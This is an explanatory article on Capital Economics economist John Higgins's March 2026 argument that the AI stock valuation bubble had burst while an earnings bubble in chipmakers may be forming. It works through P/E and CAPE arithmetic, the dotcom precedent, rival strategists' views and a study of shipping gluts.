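# Has the AI stock bubble already burst? John Higgins's March 2026 argument about valuations and earnings

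## How earnings and valuations make up a share price

"AI bubble" refers to the suspicion that, since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, investors in the US stock market have pushed the shares of companies involved in artificial intelligence far above what those companies are worth. The financial press argued over it through the second half of 2025. In March 2026 John Higgins, chief markets economist at Capital Economics, an independent research firm in London, told clients that the bubble in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, had already burst if a bubble is judged by how highly investors value technology shares against their earnings. He said another might be forming in the earnings themselves. *One AI bubble has already burst* (Rogelberg, 2026) quoted him as calling this kind of bubble "quite rare".

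Both halves of that claim rest on a few simple ratios, and the ratios can disagree about the same share on the same day.

### The two parts of a price

A company's earnings are its profit after costs and tax, which investors usually count per share. Dividing the share price by earnings per share gives the price-earnings ratio, or P/E. This is the commonest measure of valuation, meaning how much investors pay for each dollar of earnings. Turned round, the definition becomes an identity that holds for any profitable company at any time:

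price = earnings per share × P/E

Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $4 a share, and investors pay 25 times that (a P/E of 25), or $100 a share. If expected earnings then rise to $6 and the P/E falls to 20, the share price rises to $120 even though the valuation is lower. Earnings grew by a factor of 1.5 and the P/E shrank to 0.8 of its old level, so the price rose by a factor of 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2.

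If expected earnings then return to $4 while the P/E stays at 20, the price drops by a third, to $80. That is below its starting price, even though the share never traded at an extravagant P/E. Higgins made the same point about the whole index. In *Has the AI Bubble Burst Already?*, written for Barron's, Tatananni reported his warning that a burst valuation bubble does not rule out a big correction if corporate earnings falter.

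The P/E need not stay at 20 when earnings fall, and the size of the loss depends heavily on whether it rises or falls. If investors had always regarded the extra $2 as a windfall, they might go back to paying 25 times earnings, and the price would settle at $100, a loss of only a sixth. If they became fearful and paid 15 times, the price would halve to $60. Grantham (2026) argued in *Valuing AI* that markets tend toward the worse outcome because investors extend present conditions far into the future. In October 1929 they paid a then-record 21 times very strong earnings; in December 1974, in a deep recession, they paid 7.5 times severely depressed earnings. On that view, earnings and the P/E rise and fall together. But two dates chosen because they were extreme don't prove a rule, and over the longer record the P/E rose several times after earnings collapsed.

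### Which earnings?

Those cases come from Campbell and Shiller (2001), who assembled US data back to 1872 in *Valuation Ratios and the Long-Run Stock Market Outlook*. They used the trailing P/E, which is the share price divided by earnings over the past year. Recessions depressed earnings in 1921, 1933 and 1991, and the trailing P/E spiked in 1922, 1934 and 1992. The ratio jumped because earnings were low and investors were looking past a bad year, not because shares had become extravagantly expensive. At the top of a boom, unusually high earnings can make shares look cheap. A trailing P/E is also slow to reflect rapid growth. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, reported quarterly revenue 73% higher than a year before in early 2026, according to Rogelberg, and when a company grows that fast, last year's profit is a poor guide to this year's.

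The forward P/E deals with the delay by using forecasts. The Federal Reserve's *Asset Valuations*, published in May 2026, defines it as the ratio of equity prices to expected earnings over 12 months, using analysts' estimates. Higgins also used forward P/Es. If analysts are too optimistic, the denominator is too large and the share looks cheaper than it is. This error is hard to see from the ratio alone, because a forward P/E falls whether investors become more cautious about prices or analysts become more optimistic about profits.

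Campbell and Shiller preferred to average earnings over ten years, following the advice in Benjamin Graham and David Dodd's 1934 textbook *Security Analysis* to use at least five years, and preferably seven or ten. Their cyclically adjusted P/E, or CAPE, divides the inflation-adjusted price by the average of ten years' inflation-adjusted earnings, so a single recession or boom year moves it much less than it moves the trailing P/E. At the start of 2000 the trailing P/E of the US market was 29.6, which was high but, by Campbell and Shiller's account, not a record. The CAPE was 44.9, compared with a previous record of 28.0 in 1929.

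The imaginary share shows how much the measures can differ. Suppose the company earned $4 last year and its earnings averaged $3 a year over the past ten years, adjusted for inflation.

| Measure | Before the boom, at $100 | After forecasts rise, at $120 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward P/E | 100 ÷ 4 = 25 | 120 ÷ 6 = 20 |
| Trailing P/E | 100 ÷ 4 = 25 | 120 ÷ 4 = 30 |
| CAPE | 100 ÷ 3 = 33 | 120 ÷ 3 = 40 |

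The valuation has fallen by a fifth on the forward measure and risen by a fifth on the other two, and the forecast of $6 accounts for the whole difference. Something similar happened in 2026. In *A Timely Note from Justin Fox* (2026), a November 20 post on the blog Econbrowser, the economist Menzie Chinn set a chart of sharply lower forward P/Es for the largest technology companies beside a chart of the S&P 500's still very high CAPE.

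Siegel (2016), in *The Shiller CAPE Ratio*, set out two limitations of CAPE that matter here. The first is that it depends on how fast earnings have grown. The faster they grow, the further their ten-year average lags behind the latest figure, and the higher the CAPE. A market at 25 times last year's earnings has a CAPE of about 27 if real earnings have grown at a steady 2% a year, and about 37 if they have grown at 10%. So a high CAPE may reflect overpricing or a decade of fast growth in real earnings.

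Siegel also objected to CAPE's use of reported earnings, which follow official accounting standards. Companies often publish operating earnings too, which leave out costs they regard as one-off. Standard & Poor's own version of operating earnings averaged 15.5% above reported earnings between 1988 and 2014. The gap widens in bad years because the standards now require companies to write down assets that have lost value, while later recoveries mostly go unrecorded. In 2008, reported earnings for the S&P 500 fell 77%, while the companies' own operating earnings figures fell 27%. Because CAPE averages reported earnings over ten years, one terrible year can lower the average and raise the ratio for a decade.

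None of these ratios is much use for timing the market. Campbell and Shiller found that CAPE explained 30% of the variation in real price growth over the following ten years, which is a lot for this subject. But their other main measure, the ratio of dividends to price, explained less than 1% of the movement in prices over a single year.

They also studied how a valuation returns to its average after straying far from it. Either the share price can move or the company's payments to shareholders can catch up. In their data it was nearly always the price that moved. The starting ratio of dividends to price explained 63% of subsequent price growth up to the point where the ratio regained its average, but only 0.25% of dividend growth. In the year to November 2026, by contrast, the forward P/E of US shares fell because expected earnings rose, according to 樊 (2026) in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese account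 of the Federal Reserve's latest review of financial stability. But expected earnings are forecasts, whereas the dividends in the older study were cash that companies had paid.

### The valuation premium

Higgins was less concerned with the level of technology P/Es than with how far they stood above others. The valuation premium is the percentage by which one sector's P/E exceeds that of the shares it is compared with:

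valuation premium = (sector P/E ÷ comparison P/E) − 1

If technology shares trade at 35 times earnings and the comparison group at 20, the premium is 35 ÷ 20 − 1, or 75%. If technology shares trade at 50 times earnings instead, the premium is 150%. These multiples are round numbers for illustration, but Higgins reported premiums of about those sizes for the recent peak and the dotcom era, respectively.

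A premium removes whatever affects all shares alike, such as a change in interest rates, and isolates enthusiasm for one sector. But it does not measure how expensive shares are overall, so it can be small even when everything is overpriced. If the comparison group rises from 20 to 28 times earnings while technology stays at 35, the premium shrinks from 75% to 25%, though technology shares have not become any cheaper.

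### Who sells what to whom

The companies in the AI boom depend on one another's money. Nvidia and Broadcom design the processors that train and run AI models, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures them. Other firms supply memory, networking gear and power equipment. The main buyers are the hyperscalers, the few companies that build the largest data centers (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), along with smaller data center operators such as CoreWeave. OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI services to businesses and the public and rent much of their computing power from the hyperscalers, several of which sell AI services of their own. When Microsoft buys an Nvidia chip, the purchase is revenue for Nvidia and capital spending, or money spent on a long-lived asset, for Microsoft. Stock index sectors don't match this supply chain. The S&P 500's information technology sector includes the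 chipmakers, Microsoft and Oracle, but also software firms whose products AI may replace, while Amazon, Alphabet and Meta are in other sectors. A fall in the sector's P/E can therefore have several causes, some of them largely unrelated to chips or data centers.

### Price, value and two kinds of bubble

The St. Louis Fed's *What Is an Economic Bubble?* (2026) gives the usual definition of a bubble, in which an asset sells for much more than its intrinsic value, though investors may struggle to recognize when it does. Intrinsic or fundamental value is the present worth of all the cash an asset will ever pay its owner. Most of that cash lies in the future, so investors have to estimate the value, and their estimates are very sensitive to their assumptions.

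A textbook formula shows how sensitive. If a share will pay D next year, the payment will grow at a rate g forever, and investors require a yearly return of r, then

value = D ÷ (r − g)

With a payment of $4, a required return of 8% and growth of 4%, the share is worth $100. If growth is 5% instead, it is worth $133, and if growth is 3%, it is worth $80. Two careful analysts can easily disagree by a percentage point about profit growth in the 2030s, and therefore by tens of percent about what the share is worth today. The required return also changes. Siegel noted that the inflation-adjusted yield on long-term US government bonds had dropped from an average of 2.95% since 1871 to 0.5% in January 2015. When bonds pay so little, investors may reasonably accept a lower return on shares and pay a higher P/E.

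Even people willing to call the bubble admit the difficulty. In *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, written as AI shares were tumbling in November, Krugman (2026) conceded that he was less sure of his verdict than he had been about the housing bubble twenty years earlier, because AI is a radically new technology and old patterns might not apply. Grantham avoids estimating value altogether. His investment firm, GMO, counts any price more than two standard deviations above its long-run real trend as a bubble. This rule has the advantage that it can be computed, but it leaves out earnings, so a company's shares could qualify even if its profits had permanently tripled. A lower P/E also would not end a bubble under this rule if prices stayed high.

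Higgins's argument depends on distinguishing two kinds of bubble, which follow from the price identity. In both, the price exceeds fundamental value. In a valuation bubble, prices are far above what current or expected earnings justify, so the excess is in the P/E. In an earnings bubble, earnings or earnings forecasts are far above what can last, and prices look reasonable relative to them. Higgins told Rogelberg that people normally think of a price out of line with the fundamentals, but that here "the bubble actually may be in the earnings themselves".

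At $120, the imaginary share could be fairly priced or part of an earnings bubble. If the company can keep earning $6, buyers have paid an unremarkable 20 times earnings. If only $4 is sustainable, they have paid 30 times sustainable earnings, even though the forward P/E is still 20. The lower P/E doesn't prove that investors are ignoring this risk. At the old P/E of 25, a price of $120 would correspond to earnings of $4.80, so investors might be treating only $0.80 of the $2 increase as permanent. A CAPE of 40 would be a warning sign, but it would be just as high if the growth were real. Telling the two cases apart requires evidence about where the profits come from and whether the customers can keep paying.

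### The dotcom boom and bust, 1995–2002

The usual precedent in this debate is the internet boom. The Nasdaq Composite, an index heavy with technology companies, rose by about 600% between 1995 and its peak in March 2000, then lost 78% by October 2002. Campbell and Shiller had warned the Federal Reserve in December 1996 that valuations implied poor long-run returns, but more than four years later, with the bust under way, the S&P index was still 80% higher after inflation than when they testified. Telecom companies laid vast amounts of fiber-optic cable because they believed internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. According to the financial historian Edward Chancellor, who wrote the second part of Grantham's paper, researchers at the time had measured a doubling only every twelve months. Equipment makers such as Nortel and Lucent lent money to customers who could not otherwise afford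 their products, booked the sales as profit at once, and took the losses later when the borrowers defaulted. After the peak, revenues at internet hardware companies such as Cisco collapsed, and Cisco's shares took a quarter of a century to regain their high.

For the market as a whole, the dot-com bubble was mostly a valuation bubble, as people usually remember it. Campbell and Shiller observed in early 2001 that earnings had grown well but not exceptionally, while the growth of prices had broken all records. But the equipment makers' profits were partly a product of the boom, so some of the bubble was in earnings too. Estimates of how far profits fell depend on the accounts used. Reported earnings of the S&P 500 dropped 55% in the recession of 2001 by Siegel's figures, while after-tax profits in the national accounts dropped 24%. The national accounts leave out write-downs like the $99 billion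 that the merged company AOL Time Warner took in 2002. Economy-wide profits are only a rough guide to those of Nasdaq companies, but a 24% fall would leave much of the Nasdaq's 78% loss attributable to lower valuations.

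## What Higgins argued in March 2026

Capital Economics sells forecasts and market commentary to subscribers. Its group chief economist leads a team of 70 economists across Europe, the Americas and Asia, according to Chatham House's *Neil Shearing*. John Higgins joined in 2008 from the research company Stone & McCarthy. Before that, he ran economic and credit research in the bond division of Nomura's London arm. As chief markets economist, he oversaw the firm's services on global markets, asset allocation and currencies, according to Capital Economics' *John Higgins*.

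On March 25, 2026, Higgins sent clients a note about the AI bubble. Only subscribers can read it, so the public knows his argument through two journalists. Tatananni covered the note in Barron's the same day. Rogelberg covered it in Fortune four days later and also interviewed Higgins. Their accounts agree on the outline but conflict on some details, including what his two main figures measure.

### A conditional claim

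Higgins argued that if the relative valuation of the technology sectors is the only test of an AI bubble, "then any such bubble in the S&P 500 has already burst", as Tatananni quotes him. That test leaves out the level of the whole market and whether the companies' profits will last. In his interview with Rogelberg, Higgins was even more tentative, saying that on a valuation test "there's an argument that the bubble has burst". Rogelberg's article nevertheless opens by presenting the burst as Higgins's unconditional conclusion.

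The Next Web's later article *The AI rally looks like the dot-com bubble. The companies do not* is even further from Higgins's argument. It credits him with distinguishing a "stock bubble" from a "fundamental bubble". As evidence that the stock bubble might be deflating, it cites a drop of more than 10% in the Nasdaq-100, an index of 100 large companies listed on the Nasdaq exchange. But that is a fall in price, and Higgins was writing about relative valuation.

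The condition fits what his firm, Capital Economics, had been telling clients for months. In November 2025, its *Why we aren't worried about US tech valuations* argued that those valuations were less elevated than they seemed. Another of its notes, *S&P 500 valuation breadth gives cause for optimism*, observed that high valuations had spread across the index, whereas in the late dotcom years they had been concentrated in part of it. Since the firm had not been treating technology's valuations as the main danger, the March note reads better as an answer to people who had.

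### 75% and 150% of what?

According to Tatananni, Higgins found that the premium on information technology shares had tended to grow in recent years, though less quickly and dramatically than in the dotcom boom, and had plunged since the end of October 2025. Rogelberg gives a peak of nearly 75% in late 2024, compared with more than 150% for the IT sector in the early 2000s. But the Fortune article calls these figures price-earnings ratios, which can't be right.

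Taken literally, a P/E of 150% would mean that dotcom investors paid 1.5 times a single year's profit for technology shares, which would have been extremely cheap. Even without the percent signs, the figures don't match reported P/Es. The technology sector's forward P/E was about 50, not 150, at its peak in 2000, according to The Next Web. In late October 2025 it was 32, not 75, according to LSEG data in Krauskopf's (2026) Reuters report, *US tech stocks struggle for safe haven appeal in Iran market fallout*.

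The figures make sense as premiums, and other estimates are broadly similar. Big tech was 2.4 times as expensive as the S&P 500 in the dotcom bubble (a 140% premium) and 1.5 times as expensive more recently (a 50% premium), according to BNY's *Is big tech overvalued?*, an undated marketing page from the American bank. LPL Financial's *Fiber Optics vs. Data Centers* cites a calculation by the research firm Evercore ISI that put the median of the top ten technology companies about 45% above the index.

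These recent figures are lower than 75%, probably because of the comparison group. BNY and Evercore measured technology against the whole S&P 500, about a third of which is technology, and that pulls the benchmark up toward the sector. Higgins had used a different yardstick in a note of September 2025, which Ma (2025), in *What bubble?*, reported. There he set the big-tech sectors beside the rest of the index. A little arithmetic shows how much this matters. An index's earnings yield (earnings divided by price, or the P/E turned upside down) is the weighted average of the yields of its parts:

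1 ÷ index P/E = w ÷ technology P/E + (1 − w) ÷ P/E of the rest

Here w is technology's share of the index's market value, about one-third. Higgins put the index's forward P/E at roughly 22.6 in late September 2025. With that figure and the LSEG data from Krauskopf, the formula gives the following.

| | Autumn 2025 | March 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology forward P/E | 32 | 20 |
| S&P 500 forward P/E | 22.6 | 19.3 |
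| Implied P/E of the rest of the index | 19.7 | 19.0 |
| Premium over the whole index | 42% | 4% |
| Premium over the rest of the index | 62% | 5% |

These estimates are rough because the autumn column combines an index figure from September with a technology figure from a month later, and Higgins may have used different data. On either comparison, though, the premium had nearly vanished by the time he wrote, so "plunged" was accurate. Bloomberg's data also show a small premium for the Nasdaq 100, which had fallen 11% from its October record and traded at 21 times expected earnings, only 1.7 points above the S&P 500, as Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported on March 30.

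### When did the premium peak?

Rogelberg dates the peak to late 2024, while Tatananni describes a premium that tended to grow until October 2025. They can both be right if "tended to" describes a trend over several years rather than every month. Higgins's own September 2025 figures, as Ma gave them, support this reading. Over the first nine months of that year, the S&P 500's forward P/E rose from about 22.3 to 22.6, while the ratio for the big-tech stocks fell slightly. Most likely the rest of the index had become more expensive relative to earnings and the premium had shrunk a little. Chip shares' valuations also seem to have peaked early. Their forward P/E exceeded 35 in 2024, according to the market newsletter Yardeni QuickTakes.

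Technology's own P/E may also have peaked later than its premium. With technology steady at 32 times earnings, a rise from 18.3 to 19.7 in the P/E of the rest of the index would have been enough to cut the premium from 75% to 62%. Other shares were getting more expensive. In February 2026 Idzelis, in *The stock market looks expensive*, reported DataTrek Research's comparison of each sector's forward P/E with its ten-year average. Energy was more than 36% above its average and industrials 32% above theirs, but technology only 5.3%. Rising P/Es elsewhere could explain a slow decline in the premium during 2025, but not the plunge after October, because the implied P/E of the rest of the index hardly moved between autumn and March, while technology's fell by more than a third.

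Or Rogelberg may have misdated the peak. We would need Higgins's chart to be sure. Neither article makes clear whether Higgins calculated the premium from past or expected earnings.

Higgins's remark that technology's forward P/Es were "now the smallest since the pandemic", as Tatananni quotes it, is similarly unclear. "Smallest" fits a gap better than a ratio, so he may have meant technology's premium over the S&P 500. AllMind's *Tech stocks essentially haven't been this cheap versus the S&P 500*, a brief market summary, puts the gap between the two forward P/Es at 0.72 points, the narrowest since June 2020. This is thin evidence, but the distinction matters little because technology's P/E and its premium were both very low by recent standards.

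### Software fell on price, chips on forecasts

One obvious explanation for the sector's lower P/E was the crash in software shares. Early in 2026 investors began to fear that AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, would replace the software that businesses rent by subscription, known as software as a service (SaaS). The selloff became known as the "SaaSpocalypse". By late March Salesforce and ServiceNow, two large business software companies, had each lost about 30% of their value since the start of the year. Higgins told Rogelberg that investors had singled out software services as relatively vulnerable to AI. Goldman Sachs' *Are Technology Stocks Cheap Now?* (2026) likewise attributes the sector's decline at the start of the year chiefly to software. It also describes investors moving into "old economy" industries such as energy and basic resources, as technology companies came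 to depend more on physical infrastructure for growth.

Analysts were much less gloomy than investors about software companies, whose share prices had fallen even though forecasts had not. ServiceNow closed at $103.64 on March 26, while the median analyst's target was $180, according to FactSet's weekly report *Earnings Insight* (Butters, 2026). At another point in 2026, according to Yardeni QuickTakes, application software traded at 23.4 times expected earnings, its lowest multiple since 2014, even though its expected revenues, earnings and profit margins were all at record highs.

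Investors marked software companies down because they expected AI to work well enough to take those companies' customers, which is hard to describe as an AI bubble bursting.

Higgins answered the suggestion that software explained everything by pointing out that forward P/Es had also fallen for two other groups in the sector: chipmakers and their equipment suppliers, and hardware makers. He was right, but their P/Es had fallen for a different reason. Technology shares outside software had been resilient, according to BNY's *Time to buy tech?*, and expected earnings had soared. Nvidia reported quarterly revenue of $68.1 billion, and at the end of March its shares traded at just over 19 times expected earnings, their lowest multiple since 2019. At the start of 2026, analysts expected chip earnings to grow 65.0% that year. Yardeni QuickTakes later reported that they expected 86.5%, and that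 the chip group's P/E was 20.9, slightly below that of the S&P 500.

The same split between prices and forecasts appears in the figures for the whole sector. From December 31 to late March, technology share prices fell 9.8%, while analysts raised their estimates of the sector's first-quarter earnings by 8.0%, from $172.1 billion to $185.8 billion, as Butters found. Over the longer period since October, forecasts seem to have done most of the work. A fall in the P/E from 32 to 20 leaves it at 0.625 of its old level. If technology prices fell by 11%, like the Nasdaq 100, then

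change in expected earnings = 0.89 ÷ 0.625 ≈ 1.42

So expected earnings would have risen by about 42% in five months, and roughly three-quarters of the fall in the P/E would be due to higher forecasts.

Some of that rise is automatic, because a forecast for the next 12 months keeps moving forward. In a fast-growing industry, each month it adds is expected to bring in more profit than the month it drops. At the 43% growth that analysts expected of the technology sector for 2026, this would raise the forecast by about 16% over five months. The rest would have to come from analysts becoming more optimistic.

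Higgins's two claims are therefore connected. Technology's P/E fell mainly because analysts expected more profit, so the evidence that the valuation bubble had burst depends on forecasts that he suspected were themselves a bubble.

### Whose earnings, and what could bring them down

According to Tatananni, Higgins wrote in the note that the possible earnings bubble was in one industry group, semiconductors and semiconductor equipment, and that investors might not be overpaying for those earnings. Rogelberg applies the idea more widely, to technology companies in general and to the Magnificent Seven (Nvidia, Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Tesla). This wider version may reflect the interview, in which Higgins spoke of companies "making money from the rollout of AI".

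The narrower version is easier to defend. Bloomberg Intelligence expected the Magnificent Seven's earnings to grow by around 18%, compared with 11% for the other 493 companies in the S&P 500. Growth of 18% hardly suggests a bubble. Nvidia is the only one of the seven that is mainly a chip company. Analysts expected the chip industry's first-quarter earnings to be 95% higher than a year earlier. Butters calculated that without chip companies, the technology sector's expected earnings growth would drop from 45.1% to 20.3%.

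Higgins gave two reasons why the profits might fall. One was that demand for AI could be weaker than companies had planned for. Goldman Sachs expected $539 billion of AI capital spending in 2026, much of which would reach chipmakers as revenue. If the customers for AI services did not appear, the hyperscalers would have less reason to keep buying chips.

The other was a weaker economy, which Higgins considered the greater risk, according to Rogelberg. It could hurt AI companies' earnings, Higgins said, "even if demand for AI itself isn't really weakening much". An earnings bubble could therefore burst without any disappointment in AI. Tatananni reports a more specific scenario from the note, in which the war in Iran lasts long enough to disrupt trade.

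The war was less than a month old when Higgins wrote, but it had already halted helium production in Qatar, which supplies about a third of the world's helium, a gas that chipmakers need. Data centers had come under attack. Oil had risen 65% since the end of December, to $94.48 a barrel, which threatened to make data centers more expensive to run. Capital Economics nonetheless doubted that the war would fundamentally disrupt the AI build-out, though it might take away some of the momentum, according to the summary of the firm's March 30 note.

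War can also lower share prices without lowering profits. The war had raised fears of inflation and pushed up yields on US government bonds. Higher yields tend to lower the P/E that investors will pay, often most for technology companies, whose value depends largely on profits far in the future. But Krauskopf reported that the technology sector had fallen nearly 8% since the fighting began, in line with the S&P 500, so the war probably explains little of the collapse in technology's premium.

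On a possible fall in chip earnings, Higgins wrote that "so far, there is no sign of such a retreat". FactSet data support this. Over the previous five years, analysts had cut their earnings forecasts for the S&P 500 by an average of 1.6% during a quarter. This time they had raised their forecasts for 52 of the 73 technology companies in the index, and their estimate of quarterly earnings for the memory maker Sandisk had jumped from $3.57 a share to $13.90, according to Butters. This is good evidence that no slump had begun, but it can't show that the earnings would last, because forecasts would also rise during an earnings bubble.

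### The February forecast of a crash in 2027

In a February 20 note to clients, nearly five weeks before the March note, Higgins forecast that the next stock market bubble would burst in 2027 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The stock market bubble will burst in 2027*).

That note was mainly about a rotation, a shift of investors' money from one kind of share to another. Since the start of the year, shares in smaller companies had returned about 10 percentage points more than shares in large ones. Value shares, which are cheap relative to measures such as earnings, had beaten growth shares by about as much. Defensive shares, whose profits depend little on the state of the economy, had beaten cyclical shares by a similar margin. Higgins saw this as a possible warning. Small companies also began to outperform large ones in April 1999, after large growth companies had dominated for four years, and the dotcom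 bubble burst about 11 months later.

Higgins qualified his comparison with the dotcom cycle, when value shares pulled clearly ahead only after the bubble had burst. In 2026 they were already ahead. He also said that the shift "barely registers" against the long bull market since the financial crisis of 2007–2009. Lichtenberg objected that similar rotations have happened many times without a crash. A single precedent that matches on small companies but not on value shares is a weak basis for dating a correction. Higgins's date did not come from the rotation, however, because he had already said in September 2025 that the big correction might not come before 2027.

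In February, Higgins forecast that the bubble would burst in 2027, but in March 2026 he claimed that it had already burst. These claims contradict each other unless he was talking about two different things, which he probably was. The February forecast concerned the stock market as a whole, while the March claim concerned the valuation of technology shares relative to others. That premium had already been falling for almost four months when he made the February forecast, so he evidently did not think its fall had removed the danger.

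The burst forecast for 2027 could follow another rise in technology valuations. Capital Economics was still expecting higher prices in February, when *Why we still believe in the AI rally, and the S&P 500* predicted that the technology-led rally would resume. The burst could also be a collapse in earnings, which the March note describes and which would not require valuations to rise first. A July note listed by Capital Economics, on what could burst the "bubble" in AI earnings expectations, gives this second reading some support. But neither Tatananni nor Rogelberg mentions the 2027 forecast, so it is unclear whether Higgins had connected it to a collapse in earnings by March.

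## The case that the bubble is in earnings

Higgins had said that weaker demand for AI or a weaker economy might bring chip earnings down. Between May and August 2026, other strategists argued that earnings would fall even if neither happened, because shortages end and unusually high profit margins attract competitors.

Peter Berezin, chief economist at the investment research firm BCA Research, was the most definite. In late May he described the AI bubble as mainly an earnings bubble and said it would burst, though BCA saw no sign in its indicators of AI demand that this was imminent. In June the firm's market model showed US shares as overbought, but less so than they usually are before a bear market (a long, deep fall in prices), according to *Federal Reserve Policy Risks AI-Fueled Stock Bubble, Wall Street Warns* (Duprey, 2026). BCA thought the trouble might start with AI capital spending.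 If data centers earned less than their owners had hoped, the owners would order fewer chips.

In a BCA webcast on July 13, Berezin and his colleague Arthur Budaghyan debated two of the firm's optimists. According to BCA's announcement of the debate, the bears blamed a shortage for inflating earnings and warned of a 30–40% fall in share prices when the bubble burst. Pramanik, another BCA strategist, argued in *The Earnings Bubble Risk* that this kind of bubble harms the economy more than a valuation bubble does. Companies that believe the profits are real add capacity, so a bust leaves idle capacity as well as poorer shareholders.

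Peter Oppenheimer, chief global equity strategist at Goldman Sachs, accepted only part of this case. On August 3 he wrote that he saw no valuation bubble in technology but that "there may be an earnings bubble" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Wall Street bulls are starting to admit the earnings bubble is real*). By his figures, the sector's earnings growth over the previous ten years was well above its peaks in 2000. But he did not forecast a crash. Much as Higgins had found in March, the five largest US companies had lost almost all of their premium over the rest of the S&P 500, and Goldman called this healthy.

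Dhaval Joshi, who had recently left BCA, slightly disagreed with Berezin and said he would call it a "profit margin bubble" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *There isn't just one AI bubble, strategist says*). Chipmakers earn high margins because chips are scarce, and Joshi expects that advantage to disappear once supply catches up. He also doubts that there is a single AI bubble. He says investors bid up and then marked down software, silver (a very good electrical conductor, which they expected data centers to need) and semiconductors. By August, he thought, the semiconductor boom was already unwinding. Joshi counts any very fast gain followed by an equally fast loss as a bubble. This definition doesn't require him to estimate what anything is worth, but it could include cases in which investors learned something new.

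### Too many sales, or too much profit on each

The difference between Joshi and Berezin may sound like a quibble, but it affects what could end the boom. Earnings are sales multiplied by the profit margin, which is the part of each dollar of sales that a company keeps as profit. The price identity can therefore have three factors instead of two:

price = sales per share × profit margin × P/E

Suppose a chipmaker sells 100 chips at $10 each and spends $4 making each one, so its profit is $600. If customers buy 30 fewer chips, profit falls by 30%, to $420. If they buy all 100 but the price drops by 30%, to $7, profit halves, to $300. The lower price reduces profit more than the lost sales do, and new factories can cause it even if interest in AI doesn't fall.

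Analysts expected margins to rise across the market. According to Hussman Funds, an American investment manager, operating margins were just under 16% based on earnings through the end of 2025, and forecasts put them at almost 21% by 2027. With flat sales, a rise from 16% to 21% would increase profit by 31%, and a return to 16% would then cut it by 24%.

Berezin and Budaghyan made a similar calculation in the July debate. They said that if profit margins returned to their 2019 level, the S&P 500's forward P/E would be about 27, slightly above its March 2000 peak of about 26.5, according to 赵's Chinese report of the debate, *AI牛市走到十字路口！华尔街罕见上演多空大辩论*. The actual ratio was then close to 20, according to NeoFeed, a Brazilian business news site. Together, the two ratios imply that profits at 2019 margins would be about 26% lower than analysts expected.

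The comparison with 2000 is uneven because it removes the boom from 2026 earnings but not from 2000 earnings, which equipment makers' sales to financially weak customers had inflated. 2019 may also be the wrong standard, because technology companies, which tend to have high margins, now make up more of the index. The calculation shows how much investors are betting on margins, but it doesn't show that shares are more expensive than they were in 2000.

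It also shows how little a bubble in earnings differs from a bubble in valuations. Berezin and people who simply call shares expensive disagree mainly about which earnings to divide share prices by.

### Why a low P/E can mark a peak

In some industries, shares look cheapest when they are riskiest to buy. Memory chips are the standard example. Their makers sell nearly interchangeable products from factories that take years to build. When demand jumps, output can't keep up, so prices and profits rise sharply. The profits pay for new factories, whose output eventually pushes prices back down.

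A memory maker might earn $2 a share in a slump, $20 in a boom and $8 on average, while its share price stays at $80. Its P/E would be 40 in the slump and 4 in the boom, so an investor who waited for a low P/E would buy when earnings peak. Morningstar says Micron, an American memory maker, has traded at just three or four times earnings at the peaks of past cycles because investors knew that a glut was coming.

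But a share at 4 times boom earnings isn't in a bubble. At $80, buyers are paying 10 times average earnings and have already allowed for the slump. In an earnings bubble, they pay a normal multiple of unusually high profits. At 20 times boom earnings, the imaginary share would cost $400, or 50 times its average earnings.

Chip shares in 2026 were closer to the second case. Investors normally pay extra for growth as fast as analysts expected from chipmakers, so an average P/E suggests that they had some doubts about later years, but not that they were preparing for anything like a memory slump.

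### How rare are earnings bubbles?

Higgins called an earnings bubble "quite rare". Berezin thinks such bubbles cluster in boom-and-bust industries. According to Lichtenberg, Berezin's examples are banks before 2008 and work-from-home shares during the pandemic.

The banks fit his description. During the housing boom they booked fees and interest on mortgages quickly, while the losses on bad loans arrived years later. Citigroup earned about $21.5 billion in 2006 and lost $27.7 billion in 2008. Yet the market did not look expensive. The S&P 500's forward P/E was around 15 in 2008, about the same as before the October 1987 crash, according to Montgomery Investment Management, an Australian fund manager. Montgomery attributes the 2008 crisis to credit and borrowing rather than to overvalued shares. That is compatible with Berezin's view, since easy credit had produced much of the banks' profit.

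Work-from-home shares are a weaker precedent. Lockdowns gave companies such as Zoom, the video-calling service, a burst of new business, and many investors mistook it for a lasting rate of growth, which is the error Berezin has in mind. But at its peak in October 2020, Zoom also traded at well over 100 times expected earnings, so investors were paying too high a multiple for profits they had also overestimated.

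Earnings bubbles aren't especially rare within single industries. Telecom equipment makers had one in 2000, alongside that era's valuation bubble. But an earnings bubble big enough to make the whole stock market look reasonably priced seems rare. The banks of the 2000s are the clearest case. Chipmakers might now be important enough to have the same effect, given how much of the technology sector's expected growth came from them.

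### Overbuilding in the shipping industry

*Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (Greenwood and Hanson, 2015) investigates why companies fail to anticipate gluts, even though gluts have followed so many booms. It studies the market for dry bulk carriers, the ships that move cargoes such as coal and grain. Shipping suits this question because owners often sell ships to one another, so resale prices show what investors think a ship's future earnings are worth. Freight rates show what it is earning now.

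In data from 1976 to 2010, high shipping earnings coincided with high prices for secondhand ships and heavy orders for new ones. Investors who bought at those times later earned low returns. Earnings tended to fall back toward normal, largely because the new ships increased competition for cargo. But ship prices rose and fell far more than they would have if buyers had expected earnings to fall back.

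Greenwood and Hanson explain this with a model in which owners make two errors. They expect a surge in demand to last longer than it will, and they underestimate how many ships their rivals will order in response to it. Suppose a ship normally earns $2 million a year, a surge in demand raises this to $6 million, and a new ship takes two years to build. By the time it arrives, fading demand will have taken $2 million off annual earnings, and rivals' new ships will have taken off another $2 million. An owner who foresees neither change expects the new ship to earn $6 million a year, an owner who foresees only one expects $4 million, and an owner who foresees both expects $2 million.

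| | Foresees rivals' orders | Ignores rivals' orders |
|---|---|---|
| **Expects demand to fade** | $2 million | $4 million |
| **Expects demand to last** | $4 million | $6 million |

An owner who makes both errors expects three times what the ship will earn. If many owners make both errors, they will order more ships than the example assumes, and earnings may fall below $2 million.

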